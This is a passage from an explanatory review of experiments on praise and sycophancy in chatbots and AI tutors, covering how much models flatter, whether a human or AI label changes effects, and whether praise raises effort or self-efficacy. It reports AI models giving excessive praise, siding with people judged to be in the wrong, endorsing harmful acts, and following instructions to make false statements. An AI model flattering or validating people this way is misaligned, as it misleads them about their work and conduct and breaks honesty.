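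Some of the prompts also invited praise, because people who offered an empty statement first said they had come up with it and thought it was profound. A polite person might hesitate to contradict them too. No humans replied to the same messages, so the study can't establish whether chatbots overpraise more than people do.

Two of the researchers set the standard for "excessive" praise. They agreed well with each other, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.74 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Two American schoolteachers, each with more than 30 years' experience, then judged replies without any training in the method. Their kappa was 0.58 with each other and averaged 0.45 with the researchers. This moderate agreement shows that people outside the research team also recognized excessive praise, but it is too low to establish exactly how often it occurs. The standard may also depend on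 the setting, since a school for young children might reasonably accept compliments that would be excessive at a law firm.

It is also unclear which of the two American models flatters more. By the formula, GPT-5.4's replies contained more excessive praise. When the researchers judged replies themselves, Claude's rate was slightly higher, at 18.6% against 17.0%, but the difference was well within the margin of error. The gap between these two models and the Chinese ones is larger, but no person judged replies from Qwen or DeepSeek.

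A chatbot could also mislead a student without exceeding the limit. If it doesn't mention a serious flaw in her essay and gives no praise, its excess praise is zero, but she may still conclude that the essay is fine. Because the users weren't real, Vennemeyer and colleagues could not measure whether excessive praise changed anyone's effort or opinion of their own work.

### Real conversations and newer models

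Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) examined about 38,000 real conversations in which people asked what to do in their own lives, drawn from a sample of one million taken in March and April 2026. An automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of these conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

The classifier checked whether Claude praised people's ideas in proportion to their merit, but also whether Claude challenged people, spoke frankly and kept its position under pressure, so it is unclear how many of the 9% contained undeserved praise. Like Vennemeyer and colleagues, Anthropic found the problem concentrated in subjects where nobody can check the answer.

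Anthropic then trained newer models on invented conversations about relationships. It tested models by having them continue real conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often on relationships as Opus 4.6, and it also improved on other subjects. The new models differed in other ways too, so Anthropic does not claim that this training caused the improvement. In one conversation, a person wanted approval for their writing and eventually asked the model to estimate their intelligence from it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 replied with excessive flattery, while a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, said it didn't have enough information to judge.

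Sonnet 4.6 is also the Claude model that Vennemeyer and colleagues tested, so their figures may be too high for its successor, Claude Sonnet 5. Anthropic describes sycophancy as "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6 in its June 2026 report on the new model. But replies that were too discouraging, dismissive or moralising became slightly more common. Such replies could be as unhelpful as flattery to a student with a promising but flawed draft.

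How much a chatbot praises people can also depend on the business that uses it. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that the model followed instructions to make false but seemingly harmless statements more often than other recent Claude models. The finding is about false statements in general, but a tutoring company might want its chatbot to tell students that weak essays are excellent, and such praise could easily seem harmless.

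## Does it matter whether people believe the feedback comes from a machine?

People tend to think less of feedback when they learn that a machine wrote it, but they don't seem any better at resisting it. In a large experiment, validation made people about as sure that they were right when it was labeled as coming from an AI as when it was labeled as coming from a human. It is less certain whether people work harder when they think the feedback comes from a human, because the experiments suggesting that they do are hard to interpret.

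The "computers as social actors" hypothesis holds that people apply social rules to computers automatically. If that is right, it should hardly matter whether they believe the praise comes from a machine. But if people value praise because someone formed a judgement and meant it, this belief should matter a lot.

### Students' opinions of AI feedback

Nazaretsky, Mejia and colleagues (2024), in *AI or Human?*, asked university students to judge feedback before and after telling them whether a person or an AI had produced it. After learning the source, students favoured the human feedback more and rated the AI feedback lower. The shift was similar across fields of study, genders and academic levels. Many students objected that "the AI doesn't know me as a person", according to *Students seem to prefer teacher feedback over AI feedback*, an article from EPFL, the researchers' university in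 Switzerland.

The feedback stayed the same, so the students were responding to the information about its source. But part of the drop may be a demand effect, because they judged the same comments twice and learned in between who had written them.

Students who guessed the source wrongly tended to rate AI feedback higher, while those who guessed correctly preferred human feedback. This might mean that students like AI feedback as long as they don't recognise it. It could also mean that their opinion of the feedback shaped their guess, because they assumed that a person must have written any comment they found thoughtful.

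The meta-analysis by Kaliisa and colleagues also found that students had a slightly lower opinion of AI feedback, but the difference was not statistically significant. Even among its studies on language and writing, about 95% of the variation in results reflected real differences between studies rather than chance, so the average is of little use for predicting results in any one classroom.

Kaliisa and colleagues suggest that software and teachers may each have an advantage as sources of feedback. Feedback from software might keep students' attention on the task, and Kluger and DeNisi argued that feedback works less well when it makes people think about themselves. Feedback from a teacher might motivate students through the personal connection.

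*Response to Assessment Feedback* (Lipnevich and Smith, 2008) describes a workplace experiment in which Earley (1988) gave people who processed magazine subscriptions identical feedback from either a computer or their supervisor. Those who got it from the computer trusted it more, felt more capable and performed better, possibly because they spent less time wondering what the supervisor thought of them.

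### The same compliment from an instructor and a computer

Lipnevich and Smith varied both the praise and the labelled source of the feedback in an experiment with 464 students in introductory psychology courses at two American universities. As part of the course, the students wrote a 500-word essay about theories of motivation. A week later they saw their feedback and revised the essay for a final mark.

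Some students got no detailed feedback. Others got detailed comments that supposedly came from their instructor, and the rest got equivalent comments that supposedly came from "an intelligent computer system". In both cases, essay-scoring software actually supplied the comments on grammar and style, and the instructor and an experimenter supplied those on content. Half of the students in each group also received a compliment, and half saw the grade for their first draft.

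The compliment depended on the grade. Students who scored 80 or more out of 100 were told they had made "an excellent start", those in the 70s "a very good start", and everyone else, including students with failing drafts, "a good start".

Detailed feedback improved the final version considerably. Students who received it averaged between 79 and 83, compared with about 75 for those who did not. Whether students thought the instructor or the computer had written the feedback made no significant difference overall. Praise did not raise final scores overall, and its effect did not depend significantly on which source students were told it came from.

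Praised students even reported slightly less motivation, averaging 47.3 on a scale from 8 to 56, compared with 49.1 for students who received no compliment. The difference, about a quarter of a standard deviation, was similar under both labels. The questionnaire asked how much they had wanted to do well on the exam, which is different from enjoying the work. Perhaps students who learned they had made a good start felt less pressure to improve. Neither the compliment nor the label had a detectable effect on self-efficacy, although seeing a grade lowered it.

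The effect of a grade depended on who students thought had given it. Among students who thought their feedback came from the instructor, those who got a grade averaged 79.6 on the final version, compared with 82.7 for those who got comments but no grade. Among students who thought it came from a computer, the averages were 80.4 and 80.9. The difference was largest for the weakest quarter of students, who scored about five points lower if they thought the instructor had graded them, but about three points higher if they thought the computer had. These groups had only about 20 students each, so the exact figures are unreliable, but a bad grade may be easier to accept from a machine than from a teacher.

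Among students who saw a grade, praise raised final scores from 77.7 to 79.3. Lipnevich and Smith suggest that praise from the instructor reduced the grade's negative effect. But the benefit did not differ significantly by whether students thought the feedback came from the instructor or a computer, so the experiment doesn't show that the praise had to come from a human.

Although the instructor's comments did not lead to better essays, students rated them as more accurate and more helpful than the computer's. The presentation may have contributed, because the "instructor" used students' first names and wrote as "I" next to a picture of a professor, while the computer's comments were impersonal. Students in 2008 also had good reason to doubt that a computer could judge their grasp of psychology, but students who use chatbots every day may see this differently.

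### Working for a human teaching assistant

Students can rate human feedback more highly without changing what they do in response. Morris and Maes therefore recorded what 148 participants did during a tutorial on making pictures with code. They recruited adults online, with an average age of 37, and about half had never programmed. The tutorial's four parts covered shapes, colours, interaction and a small project of the learner's own.

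After each part, participants received comments on their code and design. One person read that they had "created a charming house scene", along with a suggestion to try more natural colours. AI-labelled feedback arrived after five seconds for 49 people and after 60 seconds for another 49. Another 50 people waited 60 seconds for comments supposedly from a human teaching assistant.

People who believed their feedback came from a human assistant spent an average of 948 seconds on each part of the tutorial, compared with 741 seconds for those who waited equally long for feedback from an AI. The difference was 0.61 standard deviations, so the average believer worked longer than roughly 73% of the AI group. Believers also kept the tutorial window active for longer, but their programs were not significantly longer or more complex.

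The result for time on task is weaker than it looks. Morris and Maes tested five measures of behaviour, which gives up to a 23% chance of at least one false positive at the usual threshold of p = 0.05. They had therefore planned to accept a result only if p was below 0.01, and for time on task it was 0.013. They point out that this correction is strict because some of the measures overlap, but the finding still needs to be replicated.

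People who waited 60 seconds for AI feedback wrote more complex programs than people who waited five seconds, but they didn't spend more time on the task. The difference in complexity met the stricter threshold (d = 0.55, p = 0.008). Morris and Maes suggest that the longer wait gave people time to think. If so, when studies compare instant feedback from software with slow feedback from teachers, some of the benefit attributed to the teachers may come from the delay.

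The three groups did not differ significantly in how helpful they found the feedback, so asking for their opinion would not have revealed any difference in effort.

### Why believers and disbelievers are not a fair comparison

The 46% who didn't believe the human label did worse than people who waited just as long for feedback they knew came from an AI. They spent less time on the task (d = 0.70) and wrote programs that were shorter (d = 0.82) and less complex (d = 0.77). About 26% of them said they had skimmed the feedback, compared with 7% to 10% in the other groups.

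Morris and Maes think people may lose interest when they suspect deception, whereas an honest AI label gives them nothing to resent. They conclude that teachers should probably label AI feedback if students are unlikely to believe a person wrote it. This advice applies to teachers who draft comments with a chatbot and send them under their own name.

But the comparison between believers and disbelievers isn't a randomised one, because each participant decided whether to believe the label.

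Comparing people by whether they believed the label can mislead, as an invented example shows. Suppose the label has no effect on how long people spend on the tutorial. In every group, half of the people are patient and spend 950 seconds on each part, and the other half are in a hurry and spend 500, so every group averages 725. Suppose also that patient people usually believe a human is reading their code, while hurried people usually doubt it. If we split the human-label group by belief, the believers average about 950 seconds and the disbelievers about 500, while the AI group averages 725. The human label then seems to make believers spend more time and disbelievers less, even though it had no effect.

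The actual results look much like this. The published effect sizes imply that the disbelievers spent about 500 seconds on each part. The average for all 50 people who got the human label is then roughly 745 seconds, almost the same as the 741 seconds in the AI group. This comparison keeps the randomly assigned groups intact, and it suggests that the human label made no overall difference to the time people spent. The label may have motivated believers and discouraged disbelievers by similar amounts, as Morris and Maes suspect, or it may have had no effect.

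Believers and disbelievers were similar on measures such as age, coding experience and opinions of AI, but these don't show how patient or conscientious someone is. Participants also reported their belief only after the tutorial, so their experience of it could have influenced their answer. Someone who submitted a few careless lines of code might have received generic-sounding comments and decided that no human had written them.

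The same problem affects the explanation for the extra effort. Believers were no more likely than others to say they felt watched or judged, but they reported more interest in the task (4.52 out of 5, against 3.83 for disbelievers). They also agreed more strongly that they would have worked just as hard without a reviewer. Morris and Maes take this as a sign that a human reader strengthens intrinsic motivation by making people feel connected to someone, as self-determination theory predicts. But people who enjoyed coding from the start would have given the same answers, and might also have been more willing to believe in the assistant.

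Morris and Maes call for experiments that vary how believable the human label is. For example, researchers could randomly give some learners a detailed introduction to the assistant and others only the word "human". Testing students who already know their assistant would be better still, since few of them would doubt that the assistant exists.

### Working for an AI judge

Expecting a machine to judge their work might also change how people do it, before they receive any feedback. Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026), in *When an AI Judges Your Work*, paid 208 online workers to write captions for 20 pictures of everyday scenes, such as a vendor squeezing oranges. About half learned that a person would judge their captions, and the others that ChatGPT would. For both groups, the criteria were how interesting and accurate a caption was and how much effort it showed.

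Workers earned a one-dollar bonus for each caption in the top 30% for its picture. This share was the same under both judges, so workers could not expect more bonuses from a more lenient judge. Both ChatGPT and three graduate students later scored every caption, regardless of which judge the workers expected.

| | Workers who expected a human judge | Workers who expected ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Average caption length (characters) | 229 | 251 |
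| Average time per caption (seconds) | 94 | 85 |
| Captions with pasted text | 10.4% | 20.1% |
| Score from ChatGPT (0–9) | 6.32 | 6.05 |
| Score from the graduate students (0–9) | 4.97 | 5.07 |
| Happiness about a high score (1–5) | 4.41 | 4.09 |

Workers who expected ChatGPT to judge their captions wrote more in less time, partly because they pasted text twice as often. Pasting suggests they had help from another program, possibly a chatbot. The difference in time disappeared when Almog and colleagues analyzed captions with and without pasted text separately, so the clearest effect of the AI judge was that people handed over more of the work.

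The effect on quality is harder to establish. ChatGPT gave higher scores to captions written for a human judge, while the graduate students gave slightly higher scores to captions written for ChatGPT. After adjusting for length, both scored the captions written for a human higher, by 0.12 to 0.21 standard deviations. Almog and colleagues conclude that people do lower-quality work for an AI judge.

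That adjustment creates a problem similar to the one with the believers. The workers chose how much to write after learning who would judge them, so the length of their captions was partly a result of the label. Longer captions also got better scores, about one point more from the graduate students for every extra 100 characters. Comparing captions of equal length therefore removes an advantage that the AI judge may have created by making people write more. An employer would get the captions at their actual length, and without the adjustment, which group did better depends on which of the two sets of scores is used.

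Almog and colleagues also asked the workers how happy they felt, apart from the money, when their judge gave them a high score. Workers with a human judge gave an average rating of 4.41 out of 5, and those with ChatGPT gave 4.09. The researchers suggest that people may have done better work for a human because they valued the approval more.

The workers answered this question right after writing their captions. Their bonuses depended on a ranking of everyone's captions, so they had probably not received any results and were imagining how they would feel. A high score is also a mark rather than a compliment, but their answers come close to measuring how much people value praise from each source. They expected to enjoy a machine's approval, though somewhat less than a person's.

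### Validation under a human or an AI label

The largest experiment on source labels appears in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026). It tested replies that told people they had behaved rightly or wrongly in a quarrel, rather than praise for their work.

Before the experiments, the researchers compared how often 11 AI models and human advisers endorsed what someone had done or planned to do. They report that the models did so 49% more often, but this figure is a difference in percentage points, not a relative increase. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the article, gives the underlying figures for 3,027 requests for personal advice. Human advisers endorsed the person's actions in 39% of replies that took a clear position, while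 the models' rates ranged from 77% to 94%, with an average of about 87%. That is a gap of 48 percentage points, which means the models endorsed people's actions more than twice as often.

These percentages exclude most replies because they didn't take a clear position. With every reply included, humans explicitly endorsed the person's actions in about 12% of cases, and the models did so in about 25% on average. The models' rate is still about twice as high, but the gap shrinks to about 13 percentage points.

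The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The community had judged every poster in this sample to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. The researchers also gave the models 6,560 statements about potentially harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature. The models endorsed the act in 47% of the replies that took a clear position. These tests ran between March and August 2025, so newer models may behave differently.

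Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with a total of 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of four quarrels and read a single reply. In one quarrel, a man shared the news of his wife's pregnancy at Christmas, although his sister-in-law had just had a miscarriage. Reddit users had judged the person in each quarrel to be in the wrong, but GPT-4o had sided with that person. In the last experiment, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds.

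| Experiment | What varied besides validation | Increase in feeling "in the right" (1–7) | Decrease in willingness to make amends (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2a, imagined quarrel, 804 people | Warm or neutral tone | 2.04 | 1.45 |
| Study 2b, imagined quarrel, 801 people | Human or AI label | 1.53 | 1.03 |
| Study 3, own conflict in a live chat, 800 people | Nothing | 1.04 | 0.49 |

The figures compare people who received validation with those who received disapproval. Making amends included apologising, trying to improve the situation and changing one's own behaviour. Cheng and colleagues also found that the replies influenced participants' messages to the other person in the quarrel. In these messages, 75% of those who had read a disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a validating one.

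Study 2b tested whether it mattered if advice was labeled as coming from a person or an AI. An AI had written all the replies, but half of the participants thought they were reading advice from another person. Validation raised participants' average rating of how right they were from about 3.6 to 5.1. The label had no significant effect on this rating or on willingness to make amends, and it didn't significantly change the effect of validation.

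The label changed participants' opinion of the adviser, so they had evidently noticed it. When the adviser was labeled human, they trusted it more, rated the same reply higher and were more willing to return for advice. The difference was largest for moral trust, which covers qualities such as honesty and integrity, at about one point on a scale from 0 to 7. Yet people who thought less of the AI were about as convinced by it. Cheng and colleagues cite other experiments in which an AI label also did not make messages less persuasive.

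The label could still have a smaller effect. Judging by the published margins of error, the experiment could have missed a difference of about half a point, a third of the total effect, in either direction between validation labeled as human and validation labeled as AI. The experiment rules out only the possibility that most of the effect depends on believing that a person wrote the validation.

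The study also can't show how much of the effect came from validation, because it had no neutral group. The researchers left one out because participants often took neutral replies as approval. In the live chat, they instructed one version of the chatbot to treat the person's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the opposite. The validated group may have become surer of themselves, the criticised group less sure, or both. An AI label might also weaken the effects of both validation and criticism, and this design can't separate the two.

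The source of praise might matter more when the praise is for someone's work. Almost anyone can have an opinion about a quarrel, but a compliment on a physics essay means more from someone who knows physics. A student might therefore discount a machine's praise if she thinks the machine can't judge her essay, or give it extra weight if she thinks the machine knows more than her teacher. In study 2b, validation had a stronger effect on people who considered the adviser objective. But Cheng and colleagues didn't assign people to see the adviser that way, and those who already agreed with a reply may have been more inclined to call the adviser objective.

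### Does the label change effort more than belief?

It probably does, because people often work hard so that someone will notice or appreciate the result, and a program can't offer that if they think nobody is behind it. But to believe a compliment, they only have to think it is accurate, and they may trust a machine to be accurate without thinking that it cares.

Some of the evidence suggests that believing the feedback comes from a human affects people's behaviour more than their judgments. In study 2b, the label made little difference to how much validation convinced people. In Morris and Maes's study, people who believed their assistant was human worked for longer. In older experiments by Morkes and colleagues and by Aharoni and Fridlund, people also behaved differently towards a supposed human but gave similar ratings.

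But the evidence on effort comes from weaker comparisons than the evidence on belief. The extra time in the coding tutorial disappears when the average includes the disbelievers, and Almog's workers wrote less for a human judge even though they pasted less. Study 2b measured beliefs about a quarrel, so it can't show how the label affects a student's opinion of her own ability.

Lipnevich and Smith found that the label had no significant effect on the same students' motivation or self-efficacy, and made no overall difference to the quality of their revised essays. Their experiment is the best evidence on actual praise, and in it the label did not appear to change effort more than belief. However, the exam was compulsory and counted towards a grade, so most students would have tried hard for any reader. A difference might be easier to find in voluntary work, where people can stop whenever they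 like.

### Compliments without a motive

A human label can also make praise less welcome if people suspect the person's motives. In *Machine talk*, Chai, Li and Huang (2026) compared reactions to flattery and praise from service robots and human staff. Across five studies, shoppers accepted flattery more readily from robots but preferred praise from humans.

Chai and colleagues explain this by the motives that shoppers saw behind the words. Shoppers thought that a human who flattered them was acting out of self-interest and that one who praised them meant well, but they didn't see either motive in a robot. For example, when a shop assistant tells a customer that a jacket looks wonderful on him, he may suspect that she says so to everyone to sell jackets, or he may think she is being kind. If a robot told him the same thing, he wouldn't be suspicious, but he also wouldn't think it was being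 kind.

This could help explain why experiments on labels give such mixed results. If a human label makes sincere praise more welcome and obvious flattery less so, a study that mixes the two might find no difference on average. That pattern also fits how people accepted the computer's flattery in Fogg and Nass's guessing game. But Chai and colleagues studied how people received compliments, and someone can enjoy a compliment without working harder or thinking more of their own ability.

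Drawing attention to the robot's thought processes made shoppers see more of a motive behind its words and strengthened their preference for praise over flattery. Giving the robot a human-like appearance didn't change the motives people saw in it. Many chatbots now show users a summary of their reasoning before answering. If this has the same effect, users might become more suspicious of a chatbot's flattery and value its sincere-sounding praise more, but confirming this would take an experiment with chatbots.

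Shoppers may also be wrong to see no motive behind a robot's praise. The shop that owns the robot wants to sell jackets as much as a salesperson does, and a company that runs a chatbot wants people to keep using it. Someone who thinks only about the machine may accept a compliment they would question from a salesperson.

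## Does praise from chatbots and AI tutors make people try harder or feel more capable?

Few experiments have changed only the praise in an AI's feedback and then measured effort or self-efficacy. The closest ones suggest that kinder feedback makes people feel more capable while they work, but they don't suggest that it makes people work harder or believe more in their ability afterwards. In some experiments, people did more after a low mark or a challenge than after approval.

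Lipnevich and Smith's 2008 experiment is still one of the few direct tests. A compliment that supposedly came from a computer had no detectable effect on students' self-efficacy. But it was one short sentence, and a chatbot might be more convincing because it can praise a particular paragraph and explain what is good about it. Theoretical papers on sycophancy, such as *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025), draw on research into human flattery. Bandura's theory also gives some reason to expect that praise from an AI raises self-efficacy, but without experiments on chatbots, this is only a prediction.

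### Why so few experiments isolate praise

Chatbots praise people without being asked, so their feedback usually mixes praise with other comments. In the study by Agostini and Picasso, every model praised all 35 groups of trainee teachers. A trial that compares AI feedback with no feedback therefore can't isolate the effect of praise.

Telling a chatbot to limit its praise doesn't solve the problem. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) describes a randomised trial of a chatbot for self-reflection. Although instructed not to "automatically validate everything the user says", the chatbot praised one participant in 24% of its turns and another in 73%. It praised people who sounded unsure slightly more than people who sounded confident, but otherwise its praise depended little on what they said.

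Comparing the people who got a lot of praise in that trial with those who got little would be misleading, because the chatbot may have praised people more when they had low confidence. An experimenter has to assign praise at random, then count the compliments to check that the chatbot followed its instructions.

### A positive summary after harsh criticism

Yang, Uhde and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Supporting Peer Review Using AI-reframed Positive Summary*, came close to adding praise without changing the rest of the feedback. They asked 137 people to write a 250-word cover letter for a job in social media. At least three days later, everyone received 150 to 200 words of criticism of their letter and revised it. GPT-4 wrote the criticism, and the researchers had to tell it to be strict and harsh because it tends to be positive. One participant with degrees in marine biology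 and neurobiology read that mentioning them showed "a fundamental misunderstanding of the job's nature".

For 74 participants, the feedback ended with a 50-word summary in which GPT-4 reworded the same criticism positively. The biologist's summary called the letter "a promising foundation" and the feedback "a splendid opportunity" to improve it. The researchers also showed every participant a randomly assigned score of either 4 or 2 out of 5. They did not tell participants who had written the feedback, and only a minority guessed that it was ChatGPT.

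| | Criticism only | Criticism and positive summary |
|---|---|---|
| How positive the feedback felt (1–7) | 3.92 | 4.74 |
| Feeling free to do things their own way (1–7) | 4.41 | 4.98 |
| Feeling competent while revising (1–7) | 4.39 | 5.02 |
| Fairness of the feedback (1–7) | 5.45 | 6.17 |
| Own rating of their effort and revised letter (1–7) | 5.15 | 5.62 |
| Independent raters' score for the revised letter (4–20) | 13.1 | 13.3 |

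All the differences were statistically significant except the one in the raters' scores. Felt competence rose by about half a standard deviation, which is a lot for 50 words.

However, self-efficacy fell in every group. The researchers measured it after the first draft and again after the revision, using statements such as "I feel I have the skills to write a cover letter". The summary made no significant difference to the drop, but an experiment of this size would often miss a difference smaller than half a standard deviation, so the summary may have made the drop slightly smaller.

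Self-efficacy could fall while people's sense of competence rose because the two questionnaires covered different things. The competence questions were about how people had felt while reading the feedback and revising. Someone can feel capable while fixing a letter with a list of its faults in front of her and still doubt that she could write a good one alone. A researcher who asked only about feelings during the task would have concluded that the summary made people more confident in their abilities.

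The summary also had no detectable effect on how much people changed their letters. Yang and colleagues compared the words in the two drafts, giving identical drafts a similarity of 1. Similarity averaged 0.81 after a low score and 0.87 after a high one, so people revised more when they thought they had done badly. Since everyone got a score, the experiment can't show whether the low score made people revise more or the high score made them revise less. In an earlier study that Yang and colleagues cite, people performed better after hearing that they had done well. The task may explain the difference, because someone who gets a good mark on a letter can infer that it needs little fixing, which isn't a reason to put less effort into new work.

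People who got the summary nevertheless thought they had put in more effort and written a better revision. The raters, who did not know the purpose of the study, saw no difference in quality.

It may have done so by making the criticism easier to accept. When participants explained why they had or hadn't followed the feedback, 30 of the 74 who had seen the summary mentioned the feedback's quality, for example that it was fair or constructive, compared with 8 of the 63 who hadn't. Some of those who received only criticism said the tone had put them off, including one who felt attacked and changed only a few things. But on average, the criticism-only group revised as much as the others.

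The summary was only partly praise. Yang and colleagues meant it to help people see the good side of criticism, not to compliment them, and most of it repeated the advice in friendlier words. It also gave people more to read and reminded them of the main suggestions, so a neutral summary of the same length would have been a fairer comparison. Kind words may also matter more after a harsh review than in an ordinary conversation with a chatbot, where the tone is usually kind already.

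### Approval and challenge

Experiments on sycophancy change more than the amount of praise, but some record how much people write. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) reports an experiment in which 198 people drafted two emails without help and then revised them with feedback from a chatbot. People expanded their emails more with a version that put accuracy ahead of agreement than with a mildly sycophantic version that tried to be supportive and avoid direct criticism. The final emails did not differ significantly in quality. A chatbot that avoids criticism probably points out fewer problems, so the sycophantic version may have given people less to add without making them less willing to work.

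Hall and Hart reported a similar pattern in *Computers in Human Behavior* in October 2026. In their experiment, 438 people each discussed one of their own relationship problems with a chatbot that validated their views, one that challenged them, or a popular model with its default behaviour. The results given here come from a Korean blog post about the experiment, Lee (2026), *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* ("It is people who choose the AI that agrees"). People liked the validating chatbot more, enjoyed the conversation more and were keener to use it again. Those who talked with the challenging one wrote longer replies, explained their thinking in more depth and felt they had learned more. The default chatbot had much the same effects as the validating one.

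Hall and Hart plausibly interpret the longer replies as a sign that people were thinking harder, but a challenge also calls for a longer answer than agreement does. People have little to add when a friend says "You're right not to call him", but more to say when the friend asks "What would you lose by not calling?" People also reported only whether they felt they had learned something, which is not a test of what they learned. Lee's post gives no effect sizes, so it is hard to judge how much these differences matter.

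Nobody in this experiment had their work or ability rated, so its results are about validation. The result for the default chatbot still matters for research on praise because, if ordinary chatbots already act like validating ones, experiments comparing a "praising" chatbot with an ordinary one may find no effect, as both groups receive plenty of approval. Naveed and Fain saw a similar result when explicitly sycophantic versions of their chatbot got no better ratings for respect, trust or satisfaction than the same model without special instructions.

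### Showing people that they are making progress

A program can also show people evidence of their success instead of complimenting them. Bandura thought success builds self-efficacy better than persuasion does, so this ought to work better than telling people they are doing well.

In *Conversation Progress Guide*, Jeong, Shin and Jeong (2025) had 22 computer science students use a chatbot to encrypt a short message with the RSA method. Some saw a progress bar that gained a marker each time they finished a step, such as generating the public key. A second AI model tracked the conversation and determined when a step was complete. The bar hid unfinished steps so that students saw only their successes. The researchers chose the older GPT-3.5 for the chatbot because it was more likely to make mistakes, and they wanted to see whether the bar would protect students' confidence when things went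 wrong.

Before and after the task, the students answered six questions about their confidence, for example whether they could calculate a public key. Confidence rose in both groups, by an average of 1.25 standard deviations with the progress bar and 1.22 with the ordinary chatbot. The gain was larger with the bar on three questions, larger without it on two, and about equal on one. Jeong and colleagues conclude that the bar raised self-efficacy significantly more than the ordinary chatbot did, but these figures don't show this. They tested whether each group had improved but did not report a test of whether one had improved more than the other.

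The students' confidence seems to have risen because they got through a difficult task, whether or not they had the bar. It is less clear that this confidence was justified. Jeong and colleagues note that, in Bandura's view, a success builds self-efficacy when people perform the action themselves, and one student completed all the steps with a single request to the chatbot. No one had to encrypt a message alone afterwards, so the study can't show whether the students had become more able or only more confident.

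Progress markers can still be useful as information. One student using the ordinary chatbot didn't realise that the right answer had already appeared and kept trying. A marker for the finished step might have helped this student, though praise such as "You're doing great!" would not have.

Messages about effort have had more success. Jeong and colleagues describe an experiment by Huang, Mayer and Usher (2020), in which an online statistics lesson used four ways of building self-efficacy. In one, students saw a message about their effort after each practice problem, worded differently for right and wrong answers. All four had positive effects, and they worked best together. A message that credits effort for a right answer resembles process praise, so this is a hopeful sign for software that praises how people work. But some of the benefit may have come from the messages after wrong answers,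 which were a different kind of feedback.

### AI feedback in courses

Trials in real courses use larger groups and work that students care about, but they test the AI's feedback as a whole rather than praise alone. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026), a paper on how to judge the quality of feedback, summarises several of them. In one trial, students who got AI feedback on their writing reported more motivation for future writing tasks than students who got only a general instruction to revise, a difference of 0.36 standard deviations. Their revisions also improved slightly more, by 0.19 standard deviations.

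The same students found the AI feedback far more useful than the general instruction, by 1.19 standard deviations. This may explain their motivation, since people are more willing to revise when they know what to change. The AI may also have complimented them, but we can't tell from the trial whether compliments affected their motivation.

Any benefit may last only as long as the feedback does. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* also describes research on AI explanations of compiler errors, the messages programmers see when a computer can't run their code. One trial tracked persistence among 257 students in an introductory course. Almost all the benefits of such feedback disappeared once students stopped receiving it.

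An AI tutor's help can even reduce persistence, whatever its tone. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 61% of the people with an AI assistant said they had used it mainly to get direct answers, and the decline in persistence was concentrated among them. People chose how to use the assistant, but those who sought answers had solved and skipped about as many problems as everyone else beforehand, so they don't seem to have been less motivated from the start. In an experiment on praise, a tutor that also gives away answers could make students less persistent, and researchers might wrongly attribute the decline to the praise.

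Comparisons between human and AI feedback have a similar problem. In *SlideItRight* (2025), about 91% of people who received human feedback responded favourably to a question about motivation, compared with 62.5% of those who received AI feedback and 61% of those who were only directed to relevant lecture slides. The AI feedback was rated the most personal. The percentages would fit groups of only 22 to 24 people, and the feedback differed in content as well as source. Still, the result suggests that feedback can feel personal without making people want to continue.

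Most of this research tested university students and other adults. The evidence on how machine praise affects children still comes mainly from older programs and robots. Results from adults are a poor guide to how primary school pupils would respond, because the effects of praise from people change with age. A chatbot that calls every student clever could do well in a trial with undergraduates and still discourage some ten-year-olds.

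### Three weeks with a journaling assistant

Most of these experiments lasted an hour or two, so they can't show whether people keep going. In *Designing a mobile chatbot-based learning journaling system for intrinsic motivation and engagement*, Scheu, Loeffler and Maedche (2026) followed 179 students in Germany who could use an app for 22 days to write about their learning. The researchers paid them to install the app and answer surveys but not to write in it, so journal entries were a fair measure of what students chose to do.

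Some students had an AI assistant that summarised what they had written, asked a question about it and suggested a fuller answer. If a student answered "Yes" when asked whether the day's classes had been interesting, the assistant might ask why. Other students had a seven-day course with explanations and model answers, some had both, and the rest had neither. Scheu and colleagues don't describe any praise from the assistant, so their study tests attention and help without deliberate compliments.

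The assistant did not make students enjoy the journal more or feel more competent at it. Students who had it wrote longer answers, averaging 71 characters, compared with 51 for students with neither feature. But students could accept the assistant's wording in place of their own, and in the researchers' tests it always wrote more than the user had, so the extra length may be partly the assistant's writing. Nearly half of the students with access never used it after the introduction, and they wrote no more than students without it.

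The course with model answers slightly raised students' reported enjoyment of the journal and their sense of competence. Watching others succeed is another of Bandura's sources of self-efficacy, and the examples may have shown students that they could write good answers themselves. Yet students who had it were much less likely to write on ten or more days, and many stopped a day after finishing the course. This is a good reason to record what people do after an AI tutor praises them, as well as how they feel about it.

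Scheu and colleagues also describe a study by Liu and Reinders (2025) that compared two chatbots for coaching students in learning. One followed a script, and the other used ChatGPT with instructions to be friendly and constructive. Students' motivation developed better with the ChatGPT version. That version was also more flexible and more novel, so its friendliness may have contributed little to the difference.

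Researchers looking for a change in self-efficacy also need to measure people's confidence in the specific task, not only their general self-efficacy. In *Tailored to you* (2026), people talked with a chatbot over five sessions, and for some of them it adapted to what it knew about them. This made no difference to their general self-efficacy, which depended heavily on its level in the first session. The study varied only how personal the chatbot was, so it didn't test praise. But a belief that stable is unlikely to change because a chatbot praised someone's essay, whereas the praise might change her confidence that she can write the next one.

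### Affirmation and conversations with other people

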